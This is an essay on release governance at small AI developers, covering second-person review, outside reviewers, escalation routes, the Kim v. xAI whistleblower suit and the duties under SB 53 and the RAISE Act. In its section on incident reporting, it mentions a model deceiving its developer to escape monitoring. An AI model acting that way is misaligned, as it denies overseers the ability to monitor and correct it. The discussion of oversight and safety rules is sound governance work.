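Many errors can get through even when a second nurse checks the first nurse's work. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that 7 of 21 pairs who had to double-check caught a planted dosing error, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who didn't have to. In some pairs, the first nurse raised a concern, but the second wrongly reassured or hurried them.

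The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* supports independent checks when hospitals use them selectively. The institute is right that a shortage of good studies doesn't show that checks fail. Selective use also suits AI developers. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, and nurses had to do many a day. A developer might release only four models a year, so a reviewer could spend two days on each without the work becoming tedious. Changes to live prompts may happen every day, so reviewers are more likely to start approving them without checking carefully.

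A shortage of staff makes second-person review difficult in both hospitals and small AI companies. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip the check, lists the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers, along with interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low. Staff at a twelve-person AI company often face the same barriers the night before a launch.

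### Why more checkers can mean less checking

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before resigning in 2026, wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and add layers of backup, so that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). But research on nuclear security gives a reason to be careful about adding layers.

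After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites, but the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons, and the design researcher Don Norman explains them with everyday examples in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

- **Common-mode error.** One cause can disable every backup. The DC-10 airliner had several hydraulic lines, but they all ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident there destroyed them together. Two reviewers who rely on the same faulty marking software have the same weakness.
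- **Shirking.** People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, but this is a guess.
- **Overcompensation.** People take more risks when they feel protected. A founder might approve a more dangerous model on the assumption that the reviewer will object if anything is wrong.

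Norman adds that dedicated workers get around any safety rule that slows them down, for example by propping open a locked door. LiteLLM's staff similarly relaxed their approval rule to speed up releases.

How much shirking matters depends on how quickly each person's effort falls as more people are added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, shows this with a simple model in which one guard working alone is 75% effective. In Sagan's version, each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so with six guards everyone's effectiveness is zero. Bunn finds it more plausible that each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion, such as 15% or 5% of its current level. Applied to people reviewing an AI model, these assumptions give the following chances that at least one of them catches a fault.

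| Number of people | Each loses 15 percentage points per addition | Each loses 15% per addition | Each loses 5% per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two people do better than one in every column of the table, even under Sagan's harsh assumption. This is reassuring for a small developer, which is unlikely to appoint six reviewers. But the table's figures are for independent errors, and shirking does more damage when errors are correlated. If having a reviewer makes both people a little careless, so that each misses 30% of faults instead of 20%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, then 19.5% of faults get past both of them. That is almost no improvement on one careful person, who misses 20%.

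Bunn had no data on which curve is right. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three ideas. Common-mode errors made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Overcompensation did no damage by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to common-mode errors.

An experiment on people monitoring an automated system suggests that individual feedback reduces shirking when people share a task. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so even their combined results were no better than one person's. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person.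 A developer could therefore keep each reviewer's notes separately and check them whenever a released model turns out to have a fault. It could also occasionally plant a known error in a practice file and tell the reviewer afterwards whether they caught it.

### The case for a single decider

Some people think a developer is safer when one person controls it, because that person can act quickly in a crisis, everybody knows who is responsible, and investors can't easily push them into a release. In an extreme case, a founder who realises a model could kill everyone, including themselves, can stop, while a large bureaucracy might carry on because nobody in it has the power to change course.

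It makes sense to let one person shut down a service when speed matters, but speed is a weak reason to skip a second person's review before publishing weights. Arcee took 33 days to train its large model, and even a full Apache-style vote would add only three days. An urgent security fix can have a shorter review.

The argument about responsibility is stronger, since the experiments show that people who share a task often try less hard. But the founder can be responsible for the decision to release, and the reviewer for judging whether the evidence supports it. If the release goes wrong, their separate records show which of them failed.

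Requiring a second person's approval does not weaken a founder's ability to resist investors. Both people must approve a release, so the founder can still refuse. Even a reviewer chosen by the investors could only block a release, not force one. The requirement also does not weaken a founder's ability to stop in a crisis.

Adding a second approver who can veto a release can make it more likely that a dangerous release is stopped, while handing the decision to a committee that votes by majority can make it less likely. Suppose the evidence of danger is unclear, and each person has an independent 40% chance of voting to stop a release that should be stopped. One person deciding alone would stop it 40% of the time, a three-person committee deciding by majority 35%, and a five-person committee 32%. If either of two people could stop it, the chance would rise to 64%. This is a fair argument for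 a single decider over a committee, but it doesn't count against giving someone else a veto.

Another argument for individual control is that it makes developers differ more from one another. If most of them are heading for disaster, greater variety improves the chance that at least one behaves much better. The usual reply, which resembles the unilateralist's curse, is that variety adds more risk than it removes because one reckless developer is enough for a dangerous release. This reply seems right for releases of open weights.

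Critics of individual control also argue that companies controlled by one person tend to have worse safety records. They contrast Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, where Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Liang Wenfeng have the final say, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Perhaps people who gain that much control tend to be unusually optimistic or fond of risk.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades offer a rough test of the critics' claim. Three of the nine companies failed overall. Two of them, xAI and DeepSeek, are on the critics' list, and the other, Mistral, has three founders. Meta, the third company on the list, passed. If the three failing grades had been assigned at random, at least two would have gone to companies on the list about 23% of the time. The results fit the critics' claim, but they could easily be due to chance, and nine companies are too few to establish the claim.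 The grades may also partly measure secrecy.

### Where a tiny team can find a reviewer

At the twelve-person developer, the safety engineer could be the second approver, but they would be judging tests they wrote and ran themselves. The model trainer who serves as the engineer's deputy understands the tests, but may have helped build the model and also works for the founder. Both the arithmetic and the hospital trials support choosing an experienced person from outside the company.

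New projects at the Apache Software Foundation borrow reviewers from outside the project. The project's own members vote on a release first, and then the committee of the Apache Incubator, which oversees new projects, votes again. Only the committee's votes are binding, so a project can't publish a release without the committee's approval. No equivalent committee exists for AI models, so a small developer has to arrange outside review itself.

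| Reviewer | Main strength | Likely cost | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert, such as an academic | Knows one danger very well | A few days' fees per release | Wants to be hired again, or has ties to the founder |
| Engineer at another small developer | Knows how such teams work | Staff time in return | Competes with the company, or returns a favour |
| Paid evaluation company | Has its own tests and staff | Probably the highest | Depends on customers who want a pass |

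**Cost.** If an expert charges $1,500 a day and needs three days for each release, four releases a year would cost $18,000, far less than hiring another engineer. A hobbyist can't spend that much, but an evening of review by a knowledgeable friend may be enough for a model well below the frontier. An evaluation company that runs its own tests could easily charge several times more than an individual expert, but its tests protect against a fault in the developer's own, which the other reviewers may not. A developer that can't afford this for every release could pay for it once a year and use the results to check the safety engineer's tests.

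**Confidentiality.** The reviewer needs the evidence file and a login to try the model, but not the weights, training data or customer list. The model's answers to questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves, so the reviewer should read them on the company's system. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for open-weight developers, who plan to give everybody the model within weeks and mainly need to protect the release date and the test questions. A confidentiality agreement should still let the reviewer report a serious danger to the authorities. Rival companies should get legal advice before they exchange release plans, because competition law may limit what they can share.

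Two companies that review each other's models have a conflict of interest, since each may be lenient in the hope of getting the same treatment. With three companies, the first can review the second, the second the third, and the third the first, so that none reviews its own reviewer. A reviewer who depends on fees is less exposed to pressure under a fixed contract, perhaps for two years, that pays the same whether or not the reviewer approves and that the founder can't end early over a refusal. The evidence file should list everyone the company asked to review the model. Otherwise, a founder could keep trying reviewers until one approved.

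An outsider also takes holidays, so a company should have two reviewers on call, either of whom can approve a release.

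## Escalation when people disagree or the decider is the problem

A second approver doesn't help if the founder publishes a model without their agreement, or if both approvers miss a fault that a service engineer can see. Second approval also doesn't cover decisions that one person may make alone, such as restarting a service after an incident. In these cases, staff need a way to escalate the decision to somebody with more authority or independence.

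### How an escalation route works

Suppose the twelve-person developer plans to publish a model on Friday. On Tuesday the safety engineer marks the model's answers to the 100 dangerous questions by hand and counts 23 correct, over the limit of 20. The founder thinks five of those answers are too vague to count, which would make the score 18. Both views are reasonable, and the company needs to have decided in advance what happens next.

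A written objection from anyone on the staff should be enough to start escalation. A few events, such as a score over the limit or a request to skip a test, should start it even if nobody objects. The objector should have to give a reason but not prove it, because the delay is meant for finding out who is right.

An objection should go directly to someone who didn't make the decision and doesn't work for whoever did. If objections have to pass through three managers who each forward 70% of those they receive, only about 34% arrive (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The recipient also needs an alternate for holidays and illness.

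The recipient should have a deadline, perhaps five working days for a release and half a day for a service that is switched off. If the deadline passes without an answer, the alternate takes over and the weights for a release remain unpublished, since silence should never count as approval for something nobody can undo. A service that is off loses money and customers every hour, and staff can switch it off again after a mistaken restart, so a missed deadline can reasonably lead to a cautious restart.

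If the recipient overrules the objector, the company should record the objection in the objector's own words, the evidence the recipient saw, the reasons for the decision and any conditions attached to it. It should also record what later event would show that the objector was right. For example, the safety engineer might predict that outsiders will get usable instructions from the model within a month, and the company can check this when the month is over.

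One employee could abuse the process by objecting to everything. To limit this, the company can treat the recipient's decision as final unless somebody brings new evidence. If the company releases four models a year and half of them draw an objection, holds of up to five working days add up to at most ten working days a year.

### When every step leads back to the founder

Start-up founders are often also the chief executive and control most of the board, so one person can decide an objection at every level of review. An engineer who appeals such a founder's decision to the chief executive is appealing to the same person. If the founder controls three of the board's five seats, an appeal to the board fails even when both other directors agree with the engineer. The shareholders could replace the directors, but the founder may hold most of those votes too.

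The founder can also get rid of the objector, as OceanGate's chief executive did more than once.

A board with enough votes to remove a founder can still fail to keep them out, because the founder's influence over employees and investors can matter more than the formal rules. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

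A founder can give up some of this control in advance. A contract can let an outsider pause a disputed release, and the program that publishes the company's models can be set to block uploads while an objection is open. The founder could still copy the weights to a new account and release them there, but that would break the contract, and the staff would know. These measures should stop some releases that come from haste or optimism, but not one the founder is determined to make.

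Founders may object that an outsider loses nothing by delaying a launch, while the company may lose customers. This is a good reason to give the outsider a deadline and a narrow question to answer, but a weaker reason to have no outsider, since the founder is biased toward launching.

### What a small developer could copy from OpenAI

OpenAI is not a small developer, but it has tried to give people other than its chief executive the power to stop a release. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a four-person Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release it considers unsafe. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, used to sit on it but left in 2024.

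Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but not on the board of the business. He can attend all the business's board meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. OpenAI agreed to this access with California's attorney general in October 2025, so the access would be hard to withdraw quietly.

Kolter described the committee's power more modestly, as the ability to "request delays of model releases" until OpenAI has dealt with particular risks. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has never needed this power or is reluctant to use it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff.

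OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group made up of employees. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that the group's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. OpenAI's safety framework did not name the members. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI stop allowing company leaders to override the group.

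The criticism is fair, because employees whose managers can reject their conclusions are only giving advice. But if nobody could override the group, it would become the final decider, and staff who thought it was wrong would need a way around it. It may matter more whether Kolter's committee hears about every override and the group's reasons before the release.

A small developer could copy much of this cheaply. It can keep the founder out of the role that reviews the founder's decisions, and give an outsider a written right to see the full evidence. It can't easily get a state attorney general to sign an agreement, but a contract with a major customer could serve a similar purpose. It could also improve on OpenAI's practice by publishing how many releases the outsider delayed each year, without disclosing the details of each delay.

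Four distinguished panel members are unnecessary. One outsider and an alternate are enough, provided that they have time to read the evidence.

### The dismissal of Devin Kim

An escalation route also has to protect the person who uses it. Devin Kim, the former engineer who is suing xAI, alleges that he warned almost everybody there who could have acted. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set out his account in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June. No court is known to have ruled on his allegations by early December 2026.

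Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had around 30 employees, and later reported to the co-founder Jimmy Ba. He alleges the following sequence:

| Date | What Kim says happened |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | He told Ba and xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, that AI safety had too few resources |
| January 2025 | He warned them that Grok could give usable help with bombs or biological weapons |
| July 2025 | He proposed stronger tests for biological risks and moved to the safety team full-time |
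| August 2025 | He sent the legal department a report on racial bias in Grok |
| 12 September 2025 | He updated Elon Musk on the project |
| 15 September 2025 | Ba fired him, in the week he was due to present to xAI's leaders |

Kim says he phoned Hendrycks during the dismissal meeting, that Hendrycks objected, and that Ba made Kim end the call. xAI then took his laptop and cut off his access. That night he asked Musk for his job back and got no reply. He also alleges that Ba had told him "AI safety is useless", and that Musk, unlike Ba, expected proper safety testing.

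If this is accurate, the escalation route failed even though the warnings reached the top of the company. Many of the complaints were about Ba, who could dismiss the person making them. Hendrycks could argue with Ba but, as an adviser, apparently couldn't pause the dismissal. Kim also lost access to his work within hours, which is a good reason to send an authorised outsider a copy of any serious objection at the start.

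xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). On 16 October Kim testified before New York City Council. A SpaceX manager, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified under oath that she was unaware of his dismissal and his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The company had missed an earlier hearing and attended this one under subpoena. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards that she believed the witness was lying. None of this amounts to an answer from xAI about why it fired Kim.

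Kim's account warrants caution because he wants damages and alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop him from receiving shares. He also now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, so Hendrycks, the most important witness for his account, is not independent of him. Kim himself says Ba gave a different reason, that the safety project was "not working out".

Kim told the council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there. This fits the Washington Post's figure of two or three people, but Kim could have been one of the newspaper's unnamed sources.

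### Whom whistleblower law protects

Kim's lawsuit relies on general California law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. His lawyers therefore connect Grok's answers about weapons to laws on explosives, and its alleged bias to laws on discrimination and consumer protection. An engineer who thinks a legal release is dangerous has a weaker case under this law.

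California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026, too late to help Kim. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. It also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

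It is unclear who belongs to this second group. A safety engineer surely would, but a service engineer who happened to notice a problem might not. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law's unclear remedies, which could make lawsuits long and expensive. This matters more at a small company, where an employee is unlikely to find another safety job internally.

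The protection covers only employees, not the volunteers who run many open-weight projects or the outside experts paid to review models. These people need protection in a contract.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must regularly share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A small developer can adopt this exclusion by adding one sentence to its procedures. Anonymity is much harder to provide, because the founder of a twelve-person team can usually guess who wrote a technical complaint.

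New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 in many ways, but its final version omits whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The New York City Council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties AI companies pay. The bill would help only where the law provides for a penalty.

A good written policy can also fail in practice. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy to be reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta.

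### Which legal duties apply to small developers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train one. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

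By a rough estimate, the group between the two consists mainly of well-funded companies with expensive models and modest sales. If one AI chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10²⁶ calculations take about 56 million chip-hours, which cost about $110 million at $2 an hour. Arcee spent about $20 million on Trinity Large, so that model was probably well below the threshold.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties under the two laws are as follows.

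| Duty | Developer below the computing threshold | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a short transparency report with each new model | No | Both states | Both states |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No | Both states | Both states |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours | The same |
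| Protect safety staff who report catastrophic risks | No | California | California |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Both states |
| Give the state three contact people | No | No | New York |

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report only has to include the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the company's website and a way to contact the company. The developer doesn't have to disclose who approved the release or whether anyone tested the model.

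The duty to report incidents is stricter, but it covers few events. In New York, a critical safety incident normally involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if the deception greatly increases such a risk. The changes to Grok's prompt and the mistaken release of WizardLM-2 would almost certainly not have qualified. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

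If only the founder understands the rules, a company could easily miss a 72-hour deadline while the founder is travelling. Large developers must give the state a first, second and third contact, which reduces this problem. But the contacts only have to answer the state's questions, and none is required to have the authority to stop a release.

Enforcement is also weaker for smaller frontier developers. The RAISE Act's main penalty clause allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it covers only large developers. New York's attorney general might find another legal basis for acting against a smaller developer, but the act doesn't provide an obvious one.

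The twelve-person developer probably has none of these duties, because it only adds a little training to somebody else's model. The original training counts when deciding whether the model is a frontier model, but a company seems to become a frontier developer only if it uses the required computing power itself.

The European Union's main threshold is the amount of computation used in training, not revenue. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is for providers of such models. Companies that sign it commit to assigning responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate. At a tiny company, one person could do several of these jobs.

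The Code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways and may exempt them from some reporting. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act's own duties are mandatory. A small company with a very large model can therefore face more demands in Europe than in either American state.

### Should small companies be exempt?

The best argument for an exemption is that much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. If a safety framework costs $300,000 a year to write, maintain and follow, that is 0.06% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 15% for one earning $2 million. Heavy rules could push small companies out and leave the largest ones with less competition. Most small developers also publish models that add little risk, so regulators would spend much of their time reading reports about those models.

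A company's revenue doesn't limit what people can do with its models. A developer that earns nothing can still give away a near-frontier model. Any harm would be the same as if a rich company had released it, and the poorer company would probably have fewer people checking the release.

Computing power is a better guide to a model's abilities than revenue, but it also misses some capable models. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

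6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which saves computing power. Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 7% of the American legal threshold. Further training would add to this, but a frontier-adjacent model could still fall well below the threshold.

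The disagreement is partly about what a regulator can measure. A developer knows its revenue and its use of computing power before a release, but testing for dangerous abilities requires skilled people, whom a small company may not have. A rule based on abilities would be fairer in principle but much harder to apply.

A reasonable compromise would leave the full safety framework to large companies and give smaller ones a few inexpensive duties if their models are close to the frontier. The duties could be to name a decision-maker and a deputy, report serious incidents, and protect anyone who raises a serious danger in good faith. Regulators could use results from independent tests to decide which models are close enough, so that a developer could not avoid the duties by skipping its own tests.

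### An escalation timetable for the twelve-person developer

In the meantime, the twelve-person developer can create its own route by appointing an outside recipient, such as a retired engineer who has tested AI models, and an alternate. Neither is one of the experts who review its releases, because staff may need to challenge those reviews. Both have two-year contracts that the founder can't end early over a decision.

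| Step | Dispute over a release | Dispute over restarting the service |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | A staff member writes to the founder and the recipient, and either service engineer blocks publishing | A staff member phones both, and the service stays off |
| Founder's reply | Within one working day | Within one hour |
| Recipient hears each side separately | By the end of the third working day | Within four hours |
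| Recipient's decision | By the end of the fifth working day | Within 12 hours |
| If the recipient doesn't answer in time | The alternate has five more working days, and the release waits | The alternate has four more hours, then the founder may restart the service with the disputed feature off |
| Written record | Within two working days of the decision | Within two working days of the decision |

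Only the recipient or the alternate can remove the block on publishing, and the release still needs its usual two approvals. The same timetable applies if the founder appeals a reviewer's refusal.

For six months after an objection, the founder needs the recipient's written agreement to fire the objector or cut off their access. The rule should be in every employment contract. The founder could still break it, but would then have to defend that decision in court.

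Staff can contact the police or a regulator about an immediate danger without finishing these steps first. The company's confidentiality agreements should state this clearly, and the procedure should list the phone numbers to call.

If the recipient charges $1,500 a day, spends two days on each of two disputes a year and receives $500 a month for being on call, the annual cost is $12,000. The alternate would add perhaps $6,000.

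In the dispute over Friday's release, the safety engineer objects on Tuesday morning, so the recipient must decide by the following Monday evening. The recipient asks an outside biologist to mark the five disputed answers without saying who thinks what. The biologist judges that three of them would help somebody make a weapon. The score is therefore 21, one over the limit, and the founder can't publish the model until the company changes and retests it.
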